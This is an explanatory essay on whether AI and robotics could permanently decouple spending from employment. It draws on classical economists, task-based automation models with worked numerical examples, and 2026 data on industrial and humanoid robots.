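# Whether AI and robots could permanently break the link between demand and employment

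## What links spending to jobs, and what breaking the link would mean

The link between demand and employment means that when people spend more on goods and services, there is more work, or higher pay if everyone already has work. A café with more customers hires another barista, and a carmaker with more orders adds a shift. Governments rely on this link when they cut taxes or interest rates in a slump, expecting the extra spending to put people back to work.

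Progress in AI and robotics has led some economists to ask whether the link between spending and jobs could break permanently. In this scenario, AI does the cognitive work and robots do the physical work, so higher spending brings more machines into use but no more people. Output grows, perhaps very fast, without any hiring. Many economists used to dismiss this possibility. A group of eminent researchers wrote in 2017 that "history books are usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* quotes that remark as typical of a scepticism that has since weakened, while a formal literature on such an economy has grown. In *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College, Daniel Susskind (2026) argues that a world without enough work for people is possible but not inevitable.

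### How a purchase becomes a job

A bakery hires a baker because customers buy bread. If they stop buying it, the bakery no longer needs the baker. Economists call the demand for labour a derived demand because it comes from the demand for what workers produce. How much demand for labour a purchase creates depends on the product's labour content, which is the share of the price that ends up as pay for human work along the whole supply chain. Part of the price of a loaf pays the baker, the miller, the lorry driver, the farmhand and the people who built the oven. The rest goes to the owners of capital and land.

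Suppose customers spend an extra $1 million on products with a labour content of 60%, in an economy where the average job pays $60,000 a year. Then $600,000 of the money becomes pay, enough for ten jobs lasting a year. In general:

jobs = extra spending × labour content ÷ average pay

At a labour content of 6%, the same million supports one job. At zero it supports none, and neither would any larger sum. Labour content also affects later rounds of spending. If the ten workers in the first case spend all their pay on similar products, $360,000 of it becomes pay again, enough for six more jobs. The single worker's spending in the second case generates only $3,600 in pay, too little for another job.

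The 60% is realistic for the present economy. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave about 60% as the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for work. (Foreign trade aside, the labour share is the average labour content of everything a country produces.) Imas found it surprising that the share has stayed so high through all the automation since the Industrial Revolution. The supply chain may be part of the explanation, because even a factory that looks fully automatic uses machines and parts that people made. For American computers and electronic products, Trammell said, capital's share is only about 50% once the whole chain is counted, and has been very stable. In that sense no product is completely automated yet, though Trammell expects that some will be.

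### When everyone already has a job

Extra spending can create ten new jobs only if ten people are free to take them. When everyone who wants work has it, firms that want to expand must hire workers away from one another by paying more. In a town of 1,000 workers, all employed, an extra $600,000 of payroll comes to $600 each. Higher prices may offset some of that, especially if firms cannot produce much more than before, so workers are better off only to the extent that pay rises more than prices. Any such gain still reaches workers because customers spent more, so the link has to include pay as well as jobs. John Stuart Mill described both outcomes in *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, where he wrote that every addition to capital gives labour "either additional employment, or additional remuneration".

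Mill seems to deny the link outright in the same chapter, writing that "demand for commodities is not demand for labour." He argues that a velvet manufacturer pays the weavers out of existing capital before selling the velvet, so the buyer only reimburses wages that someone else has advanced. Suppose a rich man stops hiring bricklayers and spends the money on velvet instead. Weavers get more work, but the capital to employ them comes from the trades that used to make the bricklayers' food and clothing. The bricklayers lose their pay, and nothing replaces it. If he switches back, labourers as a class gain, because the velvet-maker's capital moves into another trade and employs people there, while the rich man's own money employs bricklayers as well. Mill concluded that spending on products moves labour from one trade to another, and that only paying people directly adds to total employment.

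Grieve (2015), in *Debunking Mill's fourth fundamental proposition on capital*, finds this unpersuasive and argues that Mill lacked a coherent picture of the economy as a whole. The proposition is certainly weakest where people are idle. Mill admitted this in his first exception, which concerns workers who are "supported, but not fully occupied" and can produce more when demand rises. In a slump, that exception matters more than the rule. Still, Mill was right that buying and hiring are separate acts, and that buying leads to hiring only through what producers do with their capital. But he assumed that capital leaving the velvet trade would support "as much labour as before" somewhere else, which may not be true if that capital can go into robots.

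### A weak break and a strong break

A labour content of 60% is an average over everything people buy, but hiring depends on the labour content of additional spending. In a small economy with $10 million of spending and a labour content of 60%, $6 million goes to 100 workers earning $60,000 each. If spending rises to $11 million and firms meet the whole increase with machines, all 100 workers keep their jobs at the same pay. Average labour content falls only to about 55%, even though the labour content of the extra $1 million is zero. If machines continued to meet the whole increase, spending could double to $20 million and average labour content would fall to 30%, with no workers hired or dismissed.

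In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) distinguish labour's marginal productivity, the output that one more worker would add, from average output per worker. What firms will pay for labour depends on marginal productivity. The two measures usually move together, but theory doesn't guarantee that they will, and automation widens the gap between them.

Some existing jobs might remain after firms stop hiring new people, but their number would not grow with orders. A warehouse may need one safety officer whether it runs 50 robots or 500. A law may require a human signature, or a firm may keep experienced staff because replacing them would cost more than it saves.

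An economy in that condition has undergone a weak break: people still have jobs, but extra spending raises neither the number of jobs nor pay. This could barely show in the unemployment figures. Workers' pay would stay the same while the economy grew, so the labour share of income would drift towards zero even with nobody out of work. In a strong break, most people can't find a job that pays enough to live on, however much customers spend. For that to happen, machines must also take over the existing work or push its pay below the cost of living, which raises the serious question of where buyers would get their income.

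### Recession, slow adjustment or permanent break

High unemployment alone would not show that either kind of break had happened. In a recession, spending falls but its labour content does not. Each million spent still supports ten jobs, so the jobs come back when spending recovers.

Slow adjustment is harder to distinguish from a permanent break. Its best-known description is in John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which defined "technological unemployment" as unemployment that arises when we find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it. Keynes thought this was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Skidelsky points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost* (2012) that Keynes distinguished it from unemployment caused by temporary breakdowns, for which his *General Theory* later gave governments remedies.

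Under Keynes's definition, technological unemployment arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Time can reduce this unemployment, as inventors and entrepreneurs find more uses for labour and workers retrain or move. Susskind calls it frictional, because the jobs exist but people have the wrong skills, live in the wrong place, or do not identify with the work on offer. He contrasts it with structural technological unemployment, where there is not enough work for people to do. Finding new uses for labour faster does not help then, because a machine can take up each one as soon as someone thinks of it. The break between spending and jobs is permanent in this sense if neither more spending nor more time restores the link, so long as machines keep their abilities and stay cheap enough to use.

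Keynes expected people eventually to work much less. He predicted a standard of living four to eight times higher within a century, and suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work. But he thought this would happen because people would have satisfied their absolute needs and would prefer to spend their energies on other things. In the scenario of a permanent break between demand and employment, customers may still want more of everything.

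How long unemployment lasts is a poor test of whether it is permanent, at least within one career. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues as saying that wages eventually caught up with productivity in the Industrial Revolution, but that by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime, so a weaver in 1820 could not have known whether the unemployment was temporary or permanent.

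### The lump-of-labour fallacy

The usual reply to such fears is that they rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. Susskind's TED talk, *3 myths about the future of work (and why they're not true)*, traces the name to 1892 and a worker who had begun making washers with a machine. He felt guilty about producing more, as though he were taking work from his friends. He had overlooked that higher productivity makes washers cheaper, so more are sold and his friends might have more work as a result. On a larger scale, food production employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and the people who left the land found other jobs, many in industries that had not existed before.

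This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the amount of work is fixed, but it doesn't show that people will do the added work. Susskind calls the mistake of assuming they will the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". HRM Online, a magazine for personnel managers, reports his example of satellite navigation, which makes human drivers better at their job today. Once software does the driving, the same navigation will make driverless cars more efficient and won't benefit drivers at all. If cheaper rides tripled the number of journeys, the work of driving would triple too. That would require roughly three times as many drivers if people were at the wheel, but if software were driving, it would require more cars and no drivers.

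So a person can reject the lump of labour entirely, believe that human wants have no limit, and still expect the link to break, but only if they believe that machines will do the new work too. The historical record is weaker evidence on this than it seems, because in every past episode machines still could not do some large class of tasks. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty with two well-attested patterns that conflict. When the number of workers rises, people find new things for them to do and labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product rises, producers gain experience and the product gets cheaper. A machine that can do human work is both a worker and a manufactured product, so the first pattern suggests its price will hold up and the second suggests it will fall.

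### Ricardo on machinery

The dispute is two hundred years old, and David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, took both sides of it. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". He later set out his reasoning in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. If improved machines quadrupled the stockings that a given number of workers could make, while demand for stockings only doubled, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would want a return on it. Since people's desire for comforts and ornaments has no clear limit, he argued, that capital would employ the same amount of labour making something else.

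The cotton industry had seemed to support this view. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 by 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. All the cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, and many former spinners became weavers. Then power looms spread, and handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Parliament heard of the weavers' distress while Ricardo was a member, and Acemoglu and Johnson think it probably helped change his mind. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his book and withdrew his earlier opinion as it applied to workers.

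The chapter uses an arithmetical example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 invested in buildings and tools and £13,000 spent each year on wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves £2,000 of profit. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to build a machine. At the end of the year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so his capital is intact and his profit is still £2,000. But after he spends that profit on himself, only £5,500 remains for wages. The demand for labour has fallen by more than half, though the owner is no worse off. Ricardo explained that he had earlier been wrong to assume that whatever raised owners' income must also raise total output, on which workers depended.

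Total output falls in this example, from £15,000 to £7,500, which makes it different from the modern scenario. Ricardo accepted that if machinery raised output enough, everyone could gain. He also expected the savings from higher profits to rebuild the demand for labour in time. Closer to the modern scenario is another case in the same chapter, in which a farmer who employs 100 men finds that he would get a greater return by feeding horses with the food that supports fifty of them. Output can then rise while the demand for labour falls. Unless the farmer's income grows enough to employ the fifty men as well as the horses, the men have to find work in manufacturing or as servants.

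J. R. McCulloch, a Scottish economist and Ricardo's friend, was dismayed. As *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) reconstructs his argument, machines lower prices, lower prices raise demand, and the resulting growth of production re-employs the displaced workers. Imas made a similar complaint in the interview with Patel, arguing that Ricardo committed the lump-of-labour fallacy and failed to consider new jobs, whereas employment among Americans of prime working age in 2026 is close to its record. That is a fair verdict on how things turned out but a less fair reading of Ricardo, who discussed where displaced workers might go and never supposed that the quantity of work was fixed. He worried about how much owners would find it profitable to spend on wages.

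McCulloch's reasoning holds only if growing production needs people. Ricardo wrote to him on 30 June 1821 that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, "there would be no demand for labour", and nobody could consume anything without owning capital and being able to buy or hire a machine. Ricardo offered this as an extreme case to win an argument, and did not think it described any real economy. His published chapter assumes the opposite, that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and cannot be made without their labour either.

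## From partial to complete automation

Ricardo wrote about machines that always needed people in his chapter on machinery, and about machines that needed none in his letter to McCulloch. Economists now study the cases in between by dividing work into tasks. A task is a single piece of work that a person or a machine could do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation is partial when machines can do some tasks and people have to do the rest. It is complete when machines can do every task, cognitive and physical, including newly invented ones, at some finite cost. In economic models based on this idea, partial automation can raise pay for a long time, but pay can then fall steeply as automation nears completion.

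### What happens when a machine takes over a task

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) presents an influential early model of inventions that save labour but require more capital. Firms adopt these inventions only where labour is expensive enough. For example, a parcel-sorting machine that costs $15 for every hour of work it replaces saves money where sorters earn $25 an hour, but not where they earn $5. Zeira used this to explain why only highly productive countries adopt some technologies.

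In *Automation and Unemployment*, Nakamura and Zeira (2018) highlighted another result of the 1998 model. When machines take over some tasks, people in the remaining tasks work with more capital and produce more, so firms want more of them and their wages rise. Higher wages then make it worthwhile to automate still more tasks. But the model also implied that labour's share of income would eventually shrink to zero. In reality it has stayed high, so something seemed to be creating new work for people as machines took over the old.

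Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, therefore let inventors create new tasks for people as well as machines to do old ones. When a parcel company installs a sorting machine, its sorters lose their tasks, which is the displacement effect. Delivery also becomes cheaper, so customers send more parcels and the company needs more drivers. Customers may also spend what they save on other things that people make. Economists call this extra demand for workers the productivity effect. The company may also invent new tasks for people, such as maintaining the sorting machines or arranging same-day deliveries. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their framework it always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share.

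Automation by itself can raise or lower the demand for labour. A machine that costs a tenth as much as the people it replaces frees a lot of money for spending elsewhere. If it costs only 5% less, the same number of people lose their tasks but little money is freed. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this second kind of automation "so-so", and it harms workers more than a machine with large savings would.

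### How much more the industry sells

In a single industry, the productivity effect depends on how much more customers buy. The number of jobs is the quantity sold multiplied by the labour in each unit. If a yard of cloth needs half as much labour as before, employment in weaving grows only if people buy more than twice as much cloth. In Ricardo's stocking example, sales grew too little to save the jobs.

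*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) traces this relationship through two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. At first, demand was highly elastic, meaning that a fall in price brought a more than proportional rise in sales, and employment grew even as each worker produced more. A family with one change of clothes will buy far more cloth when the price halves, but a family with full wardrobes has little reason to. Once demand had become less elastic, rising productivity reduced employment. The American broadwoven textile industry had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, while primary steel went from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* stresses that employment in all three industries had first grown strongly through many decades of very rapid productivity growth.

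Bessen concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment, though it may force workers into disruptive moves between industries. The evidence supports this for partial automation. In every decade he studied, making an extra yard of cloth or ton of steel still took some human labour, and workers who left a declining industry could go to another that needed them. Once making each unit takes no labour, elastic demand no longer helps, because producing more requires no additional workers.

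### One worker and ten machines

A small numerical example shows how displacement and higher productivity combine across a whole economy. The economy has one worker and ten machines, which together make a single final product. Machines can do a share I of the tasks, and in those tasks one machine produces as much as one worker would. The tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, a standard assumption under which each task always receives the same share of total spending. While the worker does only the tasks that machines cannot do:

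output = (10 ÷ I)^I × (1 ÷ (1 − I))^(1 − I)

The first bracket measures machine input per task done by the ten machines, and the second measures labor per task done by the worker. Because spending shares are fixed, the worker receives a share 1 − I of output and the machines' owners receive the rest.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Worker's wage | Rent per machine | Wage ÷ rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
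| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | n/a |
| 25% | 3.12 | 2.34 | 0.08 | 30 |
| 50% | 6.32 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 75% | 9.87 | 2.47 | 0.74 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10.99 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 11.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

With no automation, the ten machines stand idle and the wage is 1. As machines begin to take over tasks, output grows quickly because they do work that used to take up the worker's time, and the worker can concentrate on the remaining tasks. When the share of tasks automated rises from 25% to 50%, the worker's share of output falls by a third, but output doubles, so the wage rises from 2.34 to 3.16.

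The wage peaks at about 3.18, when machines can do 54% of tasks. Beyond that, displacement is the stronger force. From 50% to 75%, the worker's share halves and output grows by only 56%, so the wage falls to 2.47. The last column shows why output growth slows. At 25%, a worker costs 30 times as much as a machine, so automating one more task saves a great deal. At 90%, the worker costs only about 11% more, so automating another task saves almost nothing. This is so-so automation, even though the machines are no worse than before.

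Above about 91% automation, there is too little work that only the worker can do to keep them fully occupied at a wage higher than a machine's rent. At 95%, the worker spends a little over half the time on human tasks and the rest doing the same work as the machines. Since either could do that work, the worker can earn no more than a machine's rent of 1. Output is then eleven times what it was before automation, but the worker's wage is the same.

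Adding machines helps the worker a great deal under partial automation. When machines can do half the tasks, doubling their number to twenty raises the wage from 3.16 to 4.47. When they can do 90%, the same doubling raises the wage from 1.10 to 2.05, and a hundred machines would raise it to 8.73, because each additional machine makes the remaining human work scarcer. At 100%, the wage stays at 1 whether there are a hundred machines or a million, which is the simplest form of a weak break.

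### Where today's economies might be on the curve

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, tried to find out whether real economies have passed the peak in wages. They proved that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker. In the example with ten machines, wages are highest when labour receives 46% of output. With twenty machines, that figure would be 39%, so a richer economy can automate further before wages begin to fall.

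Autor and Kausik estimated that the labour share in the United States, Japan and ten European countries was above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation would raise average wages. The American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They estimated that its decline accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

These estimates are fragile because the formula behind them uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars or euros. This in effect assumes that a dollar's worth of capital can replace an hour of labour in a newly automated task. In the simplest version of the formula, measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars would reverse the estimate's sign. The theory is sounder than the measurement, and it shows that wages can rise for a long time while the labour share falls. Even an exact estimate would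 describe only the effect of slightly more automation than economies have now.

### Approaching complete automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) built a more general version of this economy to study what happens as the last human tasks are automated. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. They split work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions and reading their facial expressions.

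Korinek and Suh rank these pieces by complexity, and suggest measuring it by the compute, or computing capacity, that a machine needs for each one. The ranking often differs from human intuition. Adding up figures takes almost no compute, while walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a lot. At any date, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which Korinek and Suh call the automation index. The index grows exponentially as computing improves, while people can do all the tasks throughout.

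They also assume that tasks are complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more valuable. A restaurant with plenty of cooks and no waiters gains more from its first waiter than from another cook. But labour and capital can still be substitutes within any automated task, where one can replace the other.

The model has the same threshold as the worked example. Labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks open to machines reaches K ÷ (K + L), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. The threshold is 50% with one machine per worker, about 91% with ten, and 99% with 99. How strongly tasks complement each other doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how wages change before it. Korinek and Suh also ran a case with ten machines and one worker in which tasks complement each other much more strongly. Wages rose faster and faster until machines could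 do about 80% of tasks. From around 83% wages fell sharply, losing about 85% of their value by the threshold.

In an economy like this one, workers' pay would peak shortly before they lost most of it, so rapid wage growth is poor evidence that complete automation is far away.

### The race between automation and capital

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of machines, but automation raises the return on machines, which encourages people to save and build more of them. Additional machines make human labour scarce again and push wages up, as they did at 90% in the example. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation, which reduces the number of tasks that only people can do, and capital accumulation, which increases the value of each remaining task.

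The outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative parameters, the capital stock can grow by about 18% a year once nearly everything is automated. If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages keep growing indefinitely at twice that rate, so automating 5% a year gives wage growth of 10%. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth because there are too few new machines to make full use of it. At 12% a year wages would still grow by 12%, but at 17% they would grow by only 2%. Above 18%, wages end up equal to the cost of renting a machine and stay there. These percentages come from assumptions about productivity, saving and depreciation, so they are no guide to actual growth rates. The more important result is that the same technology could help or hurt workers depending on how fast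 it arrives.

The race can also make wages fall and then recover. A new AI system may be able to do a set of tasks before there is enough compute to run it widely, so people keep doing those tasks in the meantime. As more compute is built, it competes with them and wages fall. Once people have left those tasks altogether, additional compute raises wages because it makes the remaining human work more valuable. In this model, a temporary fall in wages is therefore weak evidence of where they will settle.

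The average wage also doesn't show who gains. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in the most complex task they can do, less skilled workers lose their advantage over machines first. If some complex tasks always require humans but fewer and fewer people can do them, a shrinking elite earns ever-higher wages while nearly everyone else earns only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

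### Does human work have a maximum complexity?

These long-run outcomes assume that the distribution of task complexity has an infinite tail, so machines can come ever closer to automating every task but never do. If the tail is thick enough, wages can rise forever. But if human tasks have a maximum complexity, an exponentially growing automation index passes it in finite time. Wages then fall to the machine's level, however much people save.

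Wages could be far higher when machines can do nearly all tasks than when they can do all of them. Korinek and Suh calculate the highest wage an economy could reach at each level of automation if it had unlimited machines. In their main numerical case, when machines can do 90% of tasks, that ceiling is 100 times the wage under complete automation. At 99% it is 10,000 times that wage, and at 100% it drops to the complete-automation wage itself. Unlimited machines make human work extremely valuable as long as some tasks still require people and those tasks are essential to everything else.

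Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, all starting from a labour share of 66%. In a business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2%. Two further scenarios reach complete automation in 20 years and 5 years, a range based on a 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the slower one, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. In the faster one, they collapse after about three years. The last scenario combines a burst of automation with a long tail of tasks that machines cannot take over. Wages again collapse, and for the first few years a worker could not tell this scenario from a permanent break. But by about the ninth year enough machines exist to make labour scarce, and wages start to grow again.

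The case for an upper limit on the complexity of human tasks is that the brain has a finite capacity for computation, so there must be a most complex task it can perform. This is a strong argument about ability, because a machine that matched every human ability at a reasonable cost could do every task that people do. It doesn't settle how soon such machines will arrive, and it leaves aside tasks that society reserves for people even though machines could do them. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that enough such work could keep wages growing.

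They also considered a government that deliberately slows automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would do nothing until year 14 and then hold automation back. Wages would keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have produced.

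Complete automation in this model puts nobody out of work. Workers always find jobs at the market wage, so the model describes a weak break. Pay could still rise, though not because of extra spending, if AI also speeds up research and that research makes both machines and workers more productive. The wage would then rise with the state of technology, even though workers would no longer be scarce. Whether that wage would be enough to live on is a separate question, and depends partly on what else is scarce.

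### Can new tasks restore the link?

People displaced by past automation found new work. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, tracks the new job titles that appeared in American census records from 1940 onwards. It estimates that about 60% of employment in 2018 was in types of work that had not existed in 1940. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office occupations. After 1980, it shifted towards well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

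Autor and his co-authors also used patents to distinguish inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from inventions that make its output more valuable. The second kind led to new kinds of work and raised demand for labour, while automating inventions reduced it. Over the last four decades of their data, the negative effect of automating inventions grew, but the positive effect of the other kind did not. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a compatible conclusion from industry data, attributing three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

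New work has been plentiful, but it has not reliably kept pace with displacement. The evidence also comes entirely from a period when employers usually had to hire people for new kinds of work, because no machine could learn that work from scratch. Under complete automation, machines could do the new tasks too.

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs might not protect workers from automation, because a new job rearranges small pieces of work that people already knew how to do. Prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems, did not exist as an occupation until recently. But it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before. If machines can already do each of these pieces and combine them, they can do the new job too.

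This argument rests on the assumption that the list of basic human tasks never changes. That seems plausible, because the human brain has not acquired new faculties since 1940, even though the list of occupations has changed greatly. Still, a machine may need examples or special equipment before it can do something new, and a person who starts immediately could earn well in the meantime. If new tasks arrived quickly enough, such temporary advantages could keep many people in well-paid work. For the link between spending and jobs to break completely, machines must be able to learn new work about as quickly as people invent it.

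Acemoglu and Restrepo offer a different defence, based on what inventors find profitable. In their 2018 model, automation makes labour cheaper relative to capital, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent new tasks for people. An entrepreneur who might have developed a robot waiter when waiters were expensive could instead develop a new service that employs people. Under some conditions, this returns the economy to a stable path on which automation and new tasks advance together.

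In the same model, the economy instead automates every task if machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede in their plain-language brief on the model that new tasks need not appear as fast as automation removes old ones, and that there is "no guarantee" that the incentive to create them is strong enough.

Falling wages also help workers less under complete automation than under partial automation. They can lead employers to give new tasks to people, but only while people cost no more than machines that could do the same work. This incentive might keep people employed without making their labour scarce again. Restrepo's later work reaches a similar limit, with pay tied to the cost of the compute that could replace a worker. This answer to the objection is consistent with a weak break, although falling wages would help prevent mass unemployment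 if machines remain expensive.

Nakamura and Zeira reach a much more optimistic result, in which unemployment caused by automation disappears over time. In their model, firms adopt new machines only if wages are high, and wages are high only if new human tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones. As the number of human tasks grows, automation displaces a shrinking fraction of workers in each period. But the argument assumes that labour's share of output never falls to zero. They acknowledge that this is an assumption about the future, and defend it by pointing to the stability of the labour share in the past. Anyone who expects complete automation disputes that assumption, so the model cannot settle whether new tasks will keep arriving fast enough.

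Whether people work with machines or compete against them could also vary between kinds of work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares an economy where AI remains a tool with one where it can do some essential tasks alone and one where it can do them all. If AI remains a tool, people keep a substantial share of income however capable it becomes, because its output is worth little without them. Growiec and colleagues expect the labour share to fall steeply if AI can do every essential task. They add that machines may take longer to replace manual work than cognitive work, and that a shortage of robots could temporarily benefit manual workers at the expense of cognitive workers. Physical work would then supply what Korinek and Suh call the long tail of human tasks, and wages for people able to do it could recover even after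 AI had taken over every office job.

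## Whether robots can do the physical half of the work

Suppose a new bathroom costs $10,000, of which $3,000 pays for design, quoting and scheduling, and $7,000 pays for fitting. If AI does the planning for almost nothing, the price falls to about $7,000. More people can then afford a new bathroom, and each extra order still needs a plumber. AI that does only cognitive work therefore changes which jobs spending creates, but the link between demand and employment can break only if machines do the physical work too.

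### If AI does only the cognitive work

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models the economy as two sectors: an intelligence sector, for work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, for work that requires a physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. About 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, while about 30% of American workers need to use their feet or legs in their jobs.

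The two sectors are complements in the model, because a recipe is worth little without a cook. With Kording and Marinescu's baseline numbers:

output = (0.2 × P^(−2/3) + 0.8 × I^(−2/3))^(−3/2)

P is what the physical sector produces and I is what the intelligence sector produces. The table keeps P at 1 while I grows.

| Intelligence sector (I) | Total output | Physical sector's share of income |
|---|---|---|
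| 1 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 54% |
| 100 | 8.7 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 11.2 | 100% |

In Kording and Marinescu's model, a thousandfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by less than 11, and even unlimited intelligence would add little more. They call this intelligence saturation. Doubling the capacity for physical work would double the maximum output. As intelligence becomes abundant, almost all income goes to the people and equipment that do physical work.

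How much of that income reaches workers depends on whether higher productivity outweighs the crowding of physical jobs by people who have lost intelligence jobs. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, where the amounts of AI and physical equipment stay fixed, wages rise at first, then fall as AI takes over the last intelligence tasks. If the amount of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the transition and then level off. More physical equipment also helps wages, because it gives the people moving into physical jobs equipment to use.

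The rise and fall of wages in the baseline is an illustration, not a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to produce it, and wages never fall if the weight on the physical sector is 0.35 instead of 0.2. A firmer result is that, under their assumptions, automation can lower wages only if it also raises the share of workers in physical jobs. An economy where office workers aren't yet moving into manual work has probably not reached the point where automation lowers wages.

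Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, studied when moving to manual jobs becomes attractive to cognitive workers. In their model, AI replaces cognitive workers more easily than manual workers, so adding AI raises manual pay relative to cognitive pay. The best policy is to subsidise AI and tax ordinary machinery until cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, and then to tax AI and subsidise both machinery and manual work. Governments might therefore have reason to switch policies well before AI could do everything.

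Both models assume that machines will not replace manual workers. Kording and Marinescu treat physical equipment and physical labour as complements, using estimates from American manufacturing, where a machine has usually needed someone to run it. A robot that could do any manual job would be a substitute for that labour. Growiec and colleagues point out that robots and compute would then be the bottleneck on growth, so the income from scarce physical capacity would go to their owners rather than to workers as wages.

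### Robots in use in 2026

Factories already use robots on a large scale. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that the number of industrial robots in use rose 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Installations grew 12% in the United States but fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year after 2026, healthy for an established industry but far slower than the growth of AI.

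Most of these machines do a narrow range of repetitive tasks in places that engineers have arranged for them. Outside factories, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, and 117,000 of those were for transport and logistics, according to the IFR. Machines like these can take over a lot of physical work without being able to do a plumber's job. (Their effects on local employment are part of the labour-market evidence.)

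Humanoid robots are the main attempt at a general-purpose machine, because they can use tools, shelves and doorways built for people. *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (Reuters, 2026) reports the IFR's first count of them, which found about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. The count covers robots, with or without legs, that look human and operate autonomously in places designed for people. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the 7,000 were not doing productive work. Their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers, which are among the main early customers, had only single- or double-digit numbers of them in their plants.

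Shipments have grown quickly since then, though nobody knows the exact total. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, and Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, which brought its total for the first nine months above 38,000, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). Bank of America had forecast 90,000 for the whole year. To reach that, makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

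Most of these robots are used for entertainment, research, education or data collection, which together made up over 60% of first-half shipments, according to Counterpoint figures that Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese site DoNews. Guiding visitors or shoppers accounted for 19%, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5%. Manufacturing and logistics together took about 4,000 machines. The Chinese company AgiBot has groups of robots working on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts, and a two-armed wheeled robot from Galbot has passed acceptance tests on a production line at the battery maker CATL. But Eastmoney attributes most of the third quarter's growth to parks, shops and other public places. A customer may pay for a robot guide partly because it is a novelty, so these sales are weak evidence that a humanoid could replace a cleaner or a warehouse worker.

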